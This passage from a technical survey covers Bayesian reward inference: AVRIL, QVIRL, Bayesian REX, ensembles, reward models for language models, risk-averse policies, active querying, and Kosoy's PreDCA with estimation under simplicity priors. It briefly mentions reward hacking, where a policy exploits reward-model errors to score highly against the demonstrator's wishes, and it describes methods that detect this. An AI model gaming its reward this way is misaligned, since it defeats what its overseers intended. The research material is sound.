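In inverse reinforcement learning, the first term of the bound is the difficult one. It requires the optimal Q-values for every reward function that *q* might produce, and a gradient showing how those Q-values change with the rewards. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this with a method called AVRIL, which trains two neural networks together. A reward encoder outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each state. A Q-network outputs one set of Q-values for predicting the demonstrator's actions. The training objective, which AVRIL maximises over the recorded steps, is

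$$\sum\left[\ln\frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(s,b)}}-\mathrm{KL}(q(R)\,\|\,P(R))+\lambda\ln q\big(Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')\big)\right].$$

The last term links the networks. By the Bellman equation, the Q-network implies a reward of *Q*(*s*, *a*) − γ*Q*(*s′*, *a′*) for each step, and the term is high when the encoder assigns that reward a high probability. This makes training fast because it avoids solving a planning problem. Chan and van der Schaar themselves call the joint optimisation "theoretically suspect", because a set of Q-values belongs to a single reward function and can't reflect a distribution.

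The width of the reward distribution depends on λ, which the programmer picks, and more demonstrations wouldn't change it. Suppose the Q-network implies a reward of 0 for some step, and the prior on that reward has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The last term alone would narrow the distribution to a spike at 0, while the KL term pulls the variance back towards 1. Their sum is highest at a variance of 1 − λ, and the variance collapses to zero if λ is 1 or more.

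Bajgar and colleagues found this sensitivity in a gridworld with nine states. With λ set to 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviations fell below 0.2 in five states where Markov chain samples gave values between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 reduced eight of the nine standard deviations to less than 0.001, and lowering it to 0.1 essentially returned the prior.

AVRIL was still an advance in scale. Chan and van der Schaar applied it to records of intensive-care patients, with no simulator and no model of how patients respond to treatment. AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the other methods they tried, and the inferred reward for ventilating a patient rose as blood oxygen fell below average. This makes medical sense, but nobody knows the doctors' true reward function, so researchers can't use the records to check whether AVRIL's uncertainty estimates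 were right.

### A distribution over Q-values

QVIRL (Bajgar et al., 2026) keeps the speed of variational inference but replaces the single Q-function with a distribution over Q-functions. Like ValueWalk, it works with Q-values and derives the rewards from them. For each state-action pair, a neural network outputs the mean and standard deviation of the optimal Q-value and a short list of numbers called an embedding. Pairs with similar embeddings have highly correlated Q-values. The result is a joint normal distribution over Q-values for finite state spaces and a Gaussian process for continuous ones.

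The correlations matter because a reward is a small difference between large, related quantities. Suppose the Q-value of an action and the value of the next state each have a standard deviation of 10, with a correlation of 0.99 and a discount rate of 0.9. The reward then has a standard deviation of 1.7. Treating the two values as independent would give a standard deviation of 13.5.

Converting Q-values to rewards also requires the value of the next state, which is the maximum of several uncertain Q-values. A maximum of normal variables isn't normal. QVIRL uses an approximation that Charles Clark published in 1961, which replaces the maximum of two normal variables with a normal variable of the same mean and variance. If the variables have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, and their difference has standard deviation ω, the mean of the maximum is

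$$\mu_1\Phi(\nu)+\mu_2\Phi(-\nu)+\omega\phi(\nu),\qquad \nu=\frac{\mu_1-\mu_2}{\omega},$$

where φ and Φ are the standard normal density and its cumulative probability. With more than two actions, QVIRL takes the maximum of the first two, then the maximum of that result and the third, and so on.

For two independent Q-values with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, the maximum has a mean of 1.56 and a standard deviation of 0.83. A simpler method uses only the action with the highest mean, which gives a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. This undervalues the next state by 0.56 and, with a discount factor of 0.9, overestimates the reward by 0.51. The two methods agree when one action is clearly best. Bajgar and colleagues recommend starting with the simpler one.

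The remaining difficulty is the likelihood, since QVIRL has to average the Boltzmann formula over uncertain Q-values. It uses another approximation, which for two actions is

$$P(a)\approx\frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\dfrac{\beta\Delta}{\sqrt{1+3\beta^2s^2/\pi^2}}\right)},$$

where Δ and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the difference between the two Q-values. With β = 2 and Δ = 1, the person picks the better action 88% of the time if there is no uncertainty, and about 70% of the time if *s* is 2.

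The training loss is the negative log of these averaged probabilities, summed over the demonstrations, plus the KL divergence of the fitted reward distribution from the prior. It resembles the evidence lower bound, but the bound averages the logarithm of the likelihood, while QVIRL takes the logarithm of the average. If an action has probability 0.9 under half of *q* and 0.1 under the other half, the average logarithm is −1.20 and the logarithm of the average is −0.69. QVIRL's loss therefore penalises disagreement within *q* less than the true bound would. This may help explain why QVIRL doesn't show the overconfidence typical of variational inference, although Bajgar and colleagues don't test that explanation.

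### How close the approximation comes

Bajgar and colleagues compared QVIRL and AVRIL with ValueWalk's samples on the 100 random gridworlds from the section on Markov chains, with five short demonstrations in each.

| Measure | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% intervals | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| Demonstrator's action probabilities inside the 90% intervals | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
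| Log-density at the true reward | −2.43 | −2.44 | −7.57 |
| Distance of the reward distribution from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Share of action probability placed differently from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

The first three rows are strong evidence against AVRIL but only weak evidence for QVIRL. The true rewards were drawn from the prior, so a method that ignored the demonstrations and returned the prior would also have put about 90% of them inside its intervals. If the 3 in the stated prior is a standard deviation, that method's log-density would have been about −2.52, barely worse than QVIRL's. The last two rows are a harder test. QVIRL's reward distribution is much closer to ValueWalk's than AVRIL's is, but its predictions of the demonstrator's actions are only slightly closer.

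The methods differ more clearly in their policies. A policy planned for QVIRL's average reward function scored 71 out of 100, close to ValueWalk's 75. AVRIL scored −22, worse than a random policy's 0.

The next tests used two simulators with continuous states, Lunar Lander and a motorway-driving task called Highway. QVIRL reached the expert's performance with fewer demonstrations than the other methods and varied less between runs. The other methods caught up with 15 demonstrations on Lunar Lander and 3 on Highway.

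Finally, Bajgar and colleagues trained QVIRL on two Atari games, using only screen pixels and 20 demonstrations per game. The table includes behaviour cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions without inferring rewards, and IQ-Learn, which learns a single Q-function. The log-likelihoods are for actions in games that the methods had not seen.

| Method | Pong: score | Pong: log-likelihood | Space Invaders: score | Space Invaders: log-likelihood |
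|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 19.1 | −14.8 | 597 | −18.7 |
| IQ-Learn | 20.0 | −12.4 | 740 | −9.0 |
| AVRIL | −5.2 | −8.8 | 658 | −18.6 |
| QVIRL | 19.7 | −2.1 | 701 | −5.2 |

QVIRL played about as well as IQ-Learn, and its predictions of the demonstrator's actions were much less overconfident. They may still have been overconfident, because every method did worse than uniform guessing if the log-likelihoods are averages per action. Guessing uniformly among each game's six useful actions would give a log-likelihood of −1.8 per action. No Markov chain can supply a reference posterior for Atari, so the good calibration in gridworlds doesn't establish that the uncertainty is right at this scale.

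In the continuous tasks, QVIRL also needs a weight to balance the KL term against the likelihood, because the program evaluates both on small batches of data. Bajgar and colleagues criticise AVRIL for depending on its λ, but this weight gives QVIRL a milder version of the same problem. They also gave QVIRL the same rationality coefficient used to generate the demonstrations. When they tested wrong coefficients in gridworlds, assuming the demonstrator was slightly less rational than it really was did less harm than assuming it was more rational.

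Training took 2 to 15 minutes on one CPU core for the smaller tasks. On a GPU, it took about 90 minutes for Pong and 7 hours for Space Invaders. The demonstrators in Atari, Lunar Lander and Highway were trained neural networks, so none of these results involve inferring what a person wants.

### Sampling only the last layer

Six years earlier, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, had computed posteriors over Atari rewards with Bayesian REX, a method that needs less computation. It uses rankings of demonstrations instead of individual actions. The likelihood of a ranking is the Boltzmann formula applied to the total rewards of two recorded games, so scoring a candidate reward function requires adding up rewards but no planning. Bayesian REX first trains a neural network to summarise each screen as a short list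 of features, then freezes the network. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, and a Markov chain samples only the weights. The program adds up each game's features once, in advance, so scoring a new candidate with 64 features and 100 ranked pairs takes about 13,000 multiplications. Bayesian REX drew 100,000 samples in five minutes on a laptop.

The likelihood is also log-concave in the weights, as it is for the flat-hunter, so with a suitable prior the chain doesn't have to cross between separate peaks. This is exact inference about the weights given the rankings and these features, so the posterior doesn't include any uncertainty about the features themselves. If the network has learned to give an old box of letters and a box of rubbish the same features, every sample will assign them the same reward, and the household agent will be certain that the owner values them equally.

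Because the reward is linear in the features, the samples can also give a lower bound on a policy's performance. The program estimates the policy's average feature totals, multiplies them by each sampled weight vector, and takes a low percentile of the results, such as the 5th. Brown and colleagues used these bounds to rank policies by risk and to detect reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high inferred reward by doing something the demonstrator wouldn't want.

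### Ensembles

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained separately, usually on the same data but from different random starting points. Their average prediction serves as the estimate, and their disagreement serves as a measure of its uncertainty. This requires almost no new mathematics, but fitting several models to the same data isn't the same as sampling from the posterior.

With a normal prior, the posterior over the flat-hunter's 20 weights has a single peak. If every member of the ensemble reaches that peak, they all have the same weights, and their disagreement is zero whether the person has made 50 choices or only 5. Neural networks do end up with different weights, but how much they differ depends on the random starts and the training procedure as well as on the evidence.

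One remedy is to penalise each model for moving away from its own random starting weights, so that the models' predictions still differ where the data give no information. In a simple case with one weight, normal noise and starting points drawn from the prior, the penalty alone still understates the uncertainty. If the prior standard deviation is 1 and the correct posterior standard deviation is 0.5, the models' predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.25. Also adding suitable random noise to each model's data would correct this.

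### One reward model for many people

The methods so far assume that all the data come from a single utility function. When people disagree, a single reward model averages their preferences. In a maze where some users want the robot to go to one corner and others want it to go to another, the averaged reward can send it to a place nobody wants.

*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) describes each user with a vector *z* and makes the reward a function *r*(*s*, *z*). An encoder network takes a few comparisons from one user and outputs a normal distribution over *z*. Training maximises an evidence lower bound, which has a term for predicting the user's other choices and a KL term that keeps the distribution near a shared prior. The method is a neural version of the hierarchical prior that Chajewska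 and Koller learned from interviews.

In one test, simulated users judged a language model's responses either by helpfulness or by honesty, and the data included only pairs of responses on which the two kinds of users disagreed. An ordinary reward model built on GPT-2 predicted 50% of the choices correctly, no better than chance. Adding the user description raised accuracy to 75%, and in a test with four kinds of users it raised accuracy from 53% to 61%. Poddar and colleagues generated all the users from fixed scoring rules because they knew of no large data set of real people with diverging preferences.

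The output is an approximate posterior over *z*, so it covers uncertainty about which kind of user is answering but not about *r* itself. If a person is unlike anyone in the training data, the model still represents them in terms of the people in that data.

Comparisons also leave the scale of each user's reward undetermined, which made the learned rewards hard to optimise together. Poddar and colleagues replaced the raw reward of an outcome with the probability that the user would prefer that outcome to a random alternative. This puts every user on a scale from 0 to 1, but it is another normalisation with its own assumptions about how much each user's preferences count.

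### Reward models for language models

Language model developers train reward models on comparisons between pairs of responses, then use them to improve the language model. This training tends to exploit any errors in the reward model. *RewardUQ* (2026) surveys methods for measuring the uncertainty of reward models and finds that ensembles are the most common. It also covers the Laplace approximation, which centers a normal distribution on the highest point of the posterior and matches the curvature there. For the tea-drinker, this gives a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.83, close to the correct 0.70 and 0.85. For the two-peaked posterior, it would describe only one of the peaks.

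A large language model has too many parameters for the full calculation, so researchers apply it to a small part of the model. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) describes a version for adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it only to the final layer, which has about 512 parameters. The table shows what each kind of method produces.

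| Method | What varies | What the output represents |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Random starting points, sometimes the data too | A spread of predictions |
| Dropout | Which parts of the network the program switches off | A spread of predictions that depends on the dropout rate |
| Predicted mean and variance | Nothing, since one model outputs both numbers | An estimate of noise or disagreement in the data |
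| Gap between two responses' rewards | Nothing | How close the choice is, with no uncertainty about the rewards |
| Laplace approximation | The final layer or the adapters | An approximate posterior around one peak, with everything else fixed |
| Variational user model | The description of the user | An approximate posterior over kinds of users |

*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) uses a method similar to the one in the last row. Its model takes a few example preferences in the prompt and infers a distribution over the reward, so it can adapt to a new user without retraining.

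*RewardUQ* finds that the size and initialisation of the underlying language model affect the results most. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, and the survey concludes that many would have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

The survey counts a prediction as confident if the two responses' reward intervals don't overlap. Because the intervals are separate, this test can miss cases where the order of the rewards is certain. For example, uncertainty about how much a user values politeness widens the intervals of two equally polite responses, but doesn't affect which reward is higher. A joint posterior would capture this through the correlation between the rewards, as QVIRL does for Q-values.

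Some recent methods are only partly Bayesian. In *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use a variational objective to weight the members of an ensemble by how well they explain held-out data, then shift weight towards members that give lower rewards. This shift guards against overestimation, but it means the final weights aren't a posterior, since no evidence supports the lower rewards. The method cut the average calibration error from 0.26 to 0.19, and using it to choose the best of 16 answers raised accuracy from 55.0% to 56.5%. The reward here is the chance that a line of reasoning leads to a correct answer, so the gains are in mathematics and visual puzzles, not in modelling human preferences.

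Even a perfect posterior for a language model's reward would cover only a narrow part of what someone wants, because the data are judgements about which of two pieces of text is better. These judgements contain little evidence about what the same person would give up for a shorter commute or a safer job, so a reward model trained on them cannot reliably score such outcomes.

### Hedging against the worst candidates

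A risk-averse agent can use the posterior to avoid actions that would be terrible under some plausible utility functions. The usual measure of this risk is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average result over the worst part of the distribution, such as the worst 10%. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2020) chooses a policy by a weighted combination of the average return and the CVaR. In the first section's example, clearing the garage has an average utility of 20 and a CVaR of −100 at the 40% level. The agent would clear it only if the average had more than five sixths of the weight.

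Bajgar and colleagues give an example with a single unknown square on the shortest route to a goal. Under QVIRL's mean reward, going through the square is worth 8.0 and going around it is worth 5.2, so an agent that maximises mean reward goes through it. If the agent values the square at two standard deviations below its mean, going through is worth 2.7 and the agent takes the longer route.

The measured gains are smaller. The table shows returns in the 100 gridworlds for policies that maximised either the average return or the worst-10% CVaR. The last column uses ValueWalk's samples as the reference posterior.

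| Policy | Return under the true reward | Average return in the worst 10% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, CVaR | 75.8 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, CVaR | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| AVRIL, average | −22.2 | −86.3 |
| AVRIL, CVaR | 36.7 | 14.0 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | −4.1 |

With QVIRL, aiming for a better worst case lowered the true return by about 4 points and improved the worst case by only 0.7, well within the margin of error. Bajgar and colleagues suggest that QVIRL approximates the tails of the posterior less well than its mean. An agent that maximises the average needs only the mean reward function, but CVaR depends on the tails, where variational methods are weakest.

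The last row shows how little the demonstrations reveal. The policy that is best under the true reward looks reckless under the posterior because it crosses states that the demonstrator never visited. A cautious agent therefore tends to stay close to what it has seen. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) points out that such an agent need not copy the demonstrator everywhere. If it measures its risk relative to the demonstrator's performance, it can imitate where the rewards are uncertain and improve on the demonstrator where they are well determined.

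### Choosing what to ask next

An agent can also use the posterior to decide which demonstration or comparison to request, commonly by choosing the one with the highest expected information gain about the reward function. In the gridworlds, QVIRL improved with each new demonstration almost as quickly as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10. In Lunar Lander, choosing the starting points of short demonstrations this way worked clearly better than choosing them at random. Poddar and colleagues used a similar rule to choose comparisons in a simulated control task, and the resulting policy performed as well with half as many comparisons.

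Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose questions by the possible loss instead of the information gained. For each state, their algorithm, ActiveVaR, computes how much worse the robot's current policy is than the best policy under each sampled reward function. It asks for help in the state where the 95th percentile of this loss is highest, and stops asking when that percentile is below a safety threshold in every state. In one gridworld, a rule based on uncertainty about actions kept asking about squares next to a blue area of unknown value. Every route from those squares crossed the blue area, so knowing its value couldn't change the robot's behaviour. ActiveVaR asked about a different area.

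In a second set of tests, the robot showed people its planned routes and they marked the good and bad parts. An earlier method based on information gain learned more from each question than ActiveVaR did, but it took 866 seconds to choose a question, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

*PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines the two ideas by asking for the information that most reduces uncertainty about the robot's loss. It also proves a limit on the expected number of questions. Until the robot's policy is probably close to optimal, each question yields at least some minimum amount of information on average, and the total can't exceed the initial uncertainty. If the initial uncertainty is 10 bits and the minimum is 0.1 bits per question, the expected number of questions is at most 100. The minimum depends on the rationality coefficient β,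 and the proof assumes that the Boltzmann model describes the demonstrator correctly.

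## Sampling under a simplicity prior over all computable utility functions

Every method so far starts from a chosen family of candidates, such as lists of 20 weights, reward machines or neural networks, so it can't find a utility function outside that family. The most ambitious proposals, Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) and *Finding Goals in the World Model*, remove this restriction by giving nonzero probability to every utility function that a computer program can calculate. The formula for the posterior fits on one line, but its numerator and denominator are both very hard to compute.

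### Trading simplicity against competence

Each candidate utility function *U* gets the weight

$$w(U)=\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi\sim\xi}\left[V_U(\pi)\ge V_U(\pi^*)\right]}=2^{\,g(U)-K(U)}.$$

*K*(*U*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes *U*, so the numerator is a simplicity prior. $V_U(\pi)$ is the expected utility of following policy π, averaged over the ways the world might be, and π\* is the person's own policy. The denominator is the probability that a policy drawn at random from a distribution ξ does at least as well by *U* as π\*. The competence measure *g* is minus the base-2 logarithm of that probability. For example, if one random policy in 32 does at least as well as the person's, *g* is 5.

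Suppose one candidate utility function has *K* = 20 and *g* = 5, and another has *K* = 24 and *g* = 12. Their weights are 2^−15 and 2^−12, so the odds are 8 to 1 in favour of the second, even though it is more complicated, because the person's behaviour serves it much better.

The formula treats mistakes as a lack of competence. Suppose someone can have tea or coffee on each of five mornings, and has tea on every morning except the third. There are 32 possible sequences of drinks, and a random policy picks each with equal probability. If *U* gives a point for each tea, 6 of the 32 sequences do at least as well as the person's, so *g* is 2.4. If *U* gives a point only for this exact sequence, *g* rises to 5, but the program has to list the sequence, which takes about 5 extra bits. If the two programs are 10 and 15 bits long, the first utility function gets about 5 times the weight of the second.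 *Finding Goals in the World Model* predicts that irrational behaviour will generally work like this, because writing each lapse into the utility function adds more bits to the program than it adds to *g*.

Unlike Boltzmann choice, the formula has no rationality coefficient. It uses only the ranking of policies, so multiplying every utility by ten leaves *g* unchanged. The drawback is that a person's behaviour provides no information about the scale of their utilities, so averaging over candidates requires one of the normalisations from the section on priors.

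The factor 2^*g* takes the place of a likelihood. *Finding Goals in the World Model* justifies it by assuming strong prior knowledge that the person is good at getting what they want. It adds that a realistic version should fall again at very high values of *g*, because people aren't perfect. It also says that one bit of competence probably shouldn't count for exactly one bit of simplicity. This rate can determine which candidate is more probable. If a bit of *g* counted for only half a bit of *K*, the candidates with *K* = 20 and *K* = 24 would score −17.5 and −18, making the simpler one about 1.4 times as probable as the other. The post suggests tuning the rate on simpler test agents.

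### From a toy version to a protocol

*Finding Goals in the World Model* implements a toy version with an agent whose boundary with the world is fixed in advance. Its sets of utility functions, policies and environments are small enough for a program to calculate every term by enumeration.

The full proposal needs several things that the toy version lacks, most importantly a way to find the person in the AI's world model. That model would be a neural network, and according to the post, it is unclear, even in principle, how to identify the programs running inside one. The calculation also has to replace the person's policy with random ones and predict what would happen. The post leaves open which simplicity prior to use and how long a stretch of history a utility function should score. The proposal also lacks an efficient way to average over huge numbers of policies, environments and utility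 functions.

Choosing environments in which to compare policies is also difficult. If the comparison uses the AI's current beliefs and the person is about to die, nearly every policy does equally well and *g* is close to zero. A simplicity prior over environments avoids this problem, but the comparison then depends mostly on how the person would do in extremely simple, unrealistic worlds.

The formula also applies to anything that behaves as if it had a goal. A chess program has a very simple utility function and maximizes it better than almost any random policy, so it would score far higher than a person. The AI therefore has to identify the agent it should assist before it infers a utility function.

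PreDCA does this by looking for precursors, which are agents that could have prevented the AI from existing. The person who switched it on is a precursor, and so is a cat that could have chewed through the power cable. The AI discards hypotheses about the universe that contain suspicious precursors, such as aliens running a simulation. It then identifies the humans among the remaining precursors and maximises a combination of their utility functions. To find agents, the proposal uses the bridge transform, a mathematical operation from Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*. Given a hypothesis about the universe, the transform determines which computations the universe is running.

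Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) renames the protocol Physicalist Superimitation and redefines the user as the agent in a tight causal loop with the AI, for example someone who can read its screen while sitting in front of its camera. The AI discards any hypothesis in which no agent or more than one agent fits this description. In a fuller version, the AI infers each possible user's beliefs as well as their utility function, then chooses a policy by Nash bargaining, a standard rule for dividing gains between parties with different goals.

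The protocol is still informal. One unsolved problem is that the physics-based framework restricts which values an agent can have, in a way that seems to conflict with ordinary human preferences. Kosoy still considers this route promising. In *Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, she gives it, "or something in that vein", as her reason for thinking that a full superintelligence may be easier to align than one confined to narrow tasks.

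### The shortest program

No algorithm can compute *K*(*U*) for every utility function. Finding a 40-bit program for *U* proves that *K*(*U*) is at most 40. Proving that it equals 40 would require ruling out every shorter program, but some of those run for a very long time without producing an answer, and no general method can tell which will eventually finish. A longer search can therefore lower the estimate of *K*(*U*) but can't always show that it is final.

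One reply is that the AI only needs to make better and better guesses about *K*, using something like logical induction. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, such as "this long computation outputs 3", well before the computation finishes. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* similarly describes the whole protocol as a specification of what to maximise, not an algorithm for maximising it. In small MDPs, for instance, some learning algorithms approach Bayes-optimal behaviour without tracking every hypothesis.

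This answers the objection that an uncomputable target is useless, but it doesn't provide a usable estimate, since the known algorithm for logical induction is far too slow to run on problems of any substantial size. The guesses would also have to be very accurate, because underestimating *K* by 10 bits multiplies a candidate's weight by 1,024.

A computable substitute is the length of a program in a fixed grammar, like the one in the section on priors. Length is easy to measure, but it depends on how someone writes the program. "Daylight plus daylight" and "twice the daylight" are programs of different lengths for the same utility function, so a sampler has to recognise the two as equal or divide the probability between them.

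The choice of language matters even for *K* itself. Two general-purpose languages agree on *K* up to a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates one into the other. The constant becomes negligible for very long programs, but if it is 100 bits, switching languages could change the odds between two candidates by a factor of 2^100 or more. *Finding Goals in the World Model* describes a possible case of this problem. Its utility functions take the world model's internal states as inputs, and if those states correspond poorly to human concepts, strange utility functions could have short programs while ordinary human concerns need long ones.

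The other common substitute also counts running time. Levin search runs all programs in parallel and halves a program's share of the computing time for each extra bit of length. A program of ℓ bits that needs *t* steps finishes after about 2^ℓ × *t* steps in total. The corresponding complexity measure is ℓ + log₂ *t*, so doubling the running time counts the same as adding one bit. Programs that never finish use up only their own share of the time. The table shows the totals for programs that need 1,000 steps each, on a computer that performs a billion steps a second.

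| Length of program | Total steps | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 10^9 | 1 second |
| 40 bits | 10^15 | 13 days |
| 60 bits | 10^21 | 37,000 years |

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* says that such limits on computing resources typically make an ideal agent computable but still intractable. It notes that efficient methods exist for some much narrower priors, such as those over small MDPs, but these priors usually don't favour simple hypotheses and can't represent the real world in any detail.

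It is also hard to know when to stop searching. Suppose the best candidate so far has *K* = 24 and *g* = 12, for a score of −12, and no candidate's *g* can exceed 30. Any program longer than 42 bits then scores below −12. But there are about 9 trillion strings of 43 bits, and the programs among them could together outweigh the best candidate.

### Sampling programs with a solver

A search can rule out many programs at once instead of running each one. *Sampling for Bayesian Program Learning* (Ellis, Solar-Lezama and Tenenbaum, 2016) does this with a system called ProgramSample, which takes a grammar and a few input-output examples and samples programs that fit the examples. Each extra bit of length halves a program's probability. The system represents a program as a string of bits and expresses the requirement that it fit the examples as a logical formula over those bits. A satisfiability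 solver can then find programs that make the formula true, often after trying only a tiny fraction of the possibilities.

A solver finds solutions in an arbitrary order, so its first solution isn't a random sample. ProgramSample fixes this with random parity constraints. Each one selects a random subset of the bits that encode a program. Some constraints require the subset to contain an even number of ones, and others require an odd number. About half of the programs satisfy any given constraint, regardless of what the programs do. If 1,000 programs fit the examples, about 8 will also satisfy seven random constraints. The solver lists those 8 and the system picks one at random.

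This gives every program the same probability. To favour short programs, ProgramSample adds dummy bits, more of which are free to vary when the program is shorter. With 30 dummy bits, a 10-bit program appears in 2^20 versions and a 30-bit program in one. The probabilities in these problems can differ by a factor of more than 2^50, and that many versions make the solver too slow. ProgramSample instead treats every program above a certain length as if it had exactly that length, then rejects most of the long ones to restore the right proportions.

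Ellis and colleagues tested the sampling method on 19 text-editing tasks and three list tasks. Sampling a text-editing program took 21 to 84 seconds on average, depending on the number of examples. Drawing from the prior would have been infeasible, since the programs that fit the examples had a prior probability of 2^−50 or less in some cases. For a counting task with 80 suitable programs, the sampling frequencies closely matched the exact probabilities.

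One of the editing tasks, whose only example turns "1/21/2001" into "01", shows why a distribution is useful. The program might take the last two characters, copy everything from the last zero onwards, or output "01" for any input. Offering the user several of the most common predictions provided the right answer more often than relying on the single shortest program.

The method would be much harder to apply to utility functions. Ellis and colleagues report that it needs the whole problem in symbolic form and has trouble with numerical routines. A planner and an average over random policies are both numerical routines. The method also works best when few programs fit the data, and the largest sets in the experiments had about 10 million programs. If people's choices are noisy, every program in the grammar fits them to some degree. Even without these complications, sampling a recursive sorting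 program took 8 to 26 minutes.

### Why random walks over programs stall

An alternative is a Markov chain that makes small edits to a program. This only requires running each program, so the programs can include numerical routines. Ellis and colleagues say that such searches often find good programs but tend to get stuck near one of them, with no guarantee that the results represent the posterior.

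Small changes to a program, unlike small changes to the flat-hunter's weights, can completely change the predicted choices. In binary, changing a weight from 7 (0111) to 8 (1000) requires flipping four bits, while flipping a single bit of 7 gives 6, 5, 3 or 15.

Edits to the logic are worse. Suppose a program contains the rule "if the rent is above 1,500, then −10" and gives each of 50 observed choices a probability of 0.9. Changing "above" to "below" could reverse all the predictions, which would lower each probability to 0.1 and the likelihood by a factor of 9^50, or about 5 × 10^47. A chain would practically never accept that edit, even if it were the first step towards a better program.

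A proposal that makes several edits at once can move the chain between good programs separated by bad ones, but only if it contains the right combination of edits. With 200 equally likely edits at each step, a particular sequence of three comes up on average once in 8 million proposals. Tempering helps if the intermediate programs are only somewhat bad. If nearly all the neighbours of a good program are useless, their scores don't guide the chain toward it at any temperature, and the random walk is little better than trying programs at random.

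### Estimating a one-in-a-billion probability

Even for a single candidate, the denominator requires averaging over policies. The simplest method draws random policies and counts how many do at least as well as the person. If the true probability is *p*, the relative error after *N* independent draws is typically

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{pN}}.$$

Estimating *p* to within about 10% therefore takes about 100 successes, which requires about 100/*p* draws. At *g* = 30, *p* is 2^−30, or about one in a billion, so the estimate requires 100 × 2^30 ≈ 1.1 × 10^11 random policies. At a million policies a second, this takes about 30 hours for one candidate utility function.

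Multilevel splitting replaces the one-in-a-billion event with a series of likely ones. It uses a ladder of utility levels between that of a typical random policy and that of the person, chosen so that about half the policies above each level are also above the next. A short trial run can find suitable levels. The method then works as follows:

1. Draw *n* random policies and record the fraction that reach the first level.
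2. Discard the others and copy the survivors until there are *n* policies again.
3. Change each copy at random, rejecting any change that takes it below the level it has reached.
4. Record the fraction that reach the next level, and continue until the level equals the person's utility.

The estimate of *p* is the product of the recorded fractions. With *g* = 30, there are 30 stages, each with a probability of about 1/2, so the formula above gives a relative variance of about 1/*n* per stage. If the stages are independent and the errors small, the relative variances approximately add up, for a total of 30/*n*. An error of 10% is a relative variance of 0.01, which requires *n* = 3,000. Thirty stages of 3,000 draws come to 90,000 draws, about a million times fewer than simple counting needs.

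This figure assumes that the random changes in step 3 make the copies effectively independent again by the next stage. If each copy needs 50 changes to become independent of the others, the total is about 4.5 million, which is still far less than 10^11.

Splitting fails when there are no intermediate levels. Suppose the person knows the 30-digit binary code to a safe and *U* gives one point for opening it. A random policy that enters 29 correct digits scores zero, just like one that enters none. With no partial scores to guide it, the sampler has to guess the whole code, which takes about a billion tries.

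### Dividing by a noisy estimate

The estimate of *p* may be right on average while the weight isn't, because the weight contains 1/*p*. Suppose the estimate is equally likely to be half or one and a half times the true value. Its average is correct, but the first case doubles the weight and the second multiplies it by two thirds, so the weight is on average a third too high.

For small errors, the relative bias is about the square of the relative error, so 10% noise inflates the weight by only 1%. But the noise differs between candidates. With simple counting and 10,000 random policies, the candidate with *g* = 5 gets about 312 successes, and its weight is too high by about 0.3%. The candidate with *g* = 12 gets only 2.4 successes on average. About 9% of the time it gets none, and its estimated weight is then infinite. The bias favours the utility functions with the largest factor 2^*g*,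 under which the person looks most competent.

Adding one to both the number of successes and the number of draws prevents infinite weights but creates the opposite bias. The estimate of 2^*g* can then never exceed 10,001, although the true value is about a billion when *g* = 30.

The nested inference that Cusumano-Towner and colleagues used for their path planner is a pseudo-marginal method, in which a Markov chain stores and reuses noisy estimates of the weights. The chain samples from the exact posterior if the estimates are never negative and are right on average, up to a constant factor shared by all candidates. The path planner required only the probability of a route, but this chain requires the reciprocal of a probability *p*, and inverting a noisy estimate of *p* that is right on average doesn't give an estimate of 1/*p* that is right on average.

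One unbiased way to estimate 1/*p* is to draw random policies until one does at least as well as the person, then use the number of draws as the estimate. For any *p*, this takes 1/*p* draws on average, which is 32 when *p* is 1/32 but again about a billion when *g* is 30.

The same idea works with splitting. At each level, the program draws policies until 1,500 reach the next level, then divides the number of draws by 1,500. Multiplying the results for all 30 levels gives an estimate of 1/*p* with an error of about 10%, again using about 90,000 draws in total. The estimate is exactly right on average only if the draws at every level are independent. Altered copies of earlier policies are only approximately independent, so the chain would only approximately sample from the posterior.

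Noise also slows the chain. If the chain stores a weight that is 100 times too high, it will reject nearly every move to an equally good candidate and may not move for hundreds of steps.

### "Act exactly like this brain"

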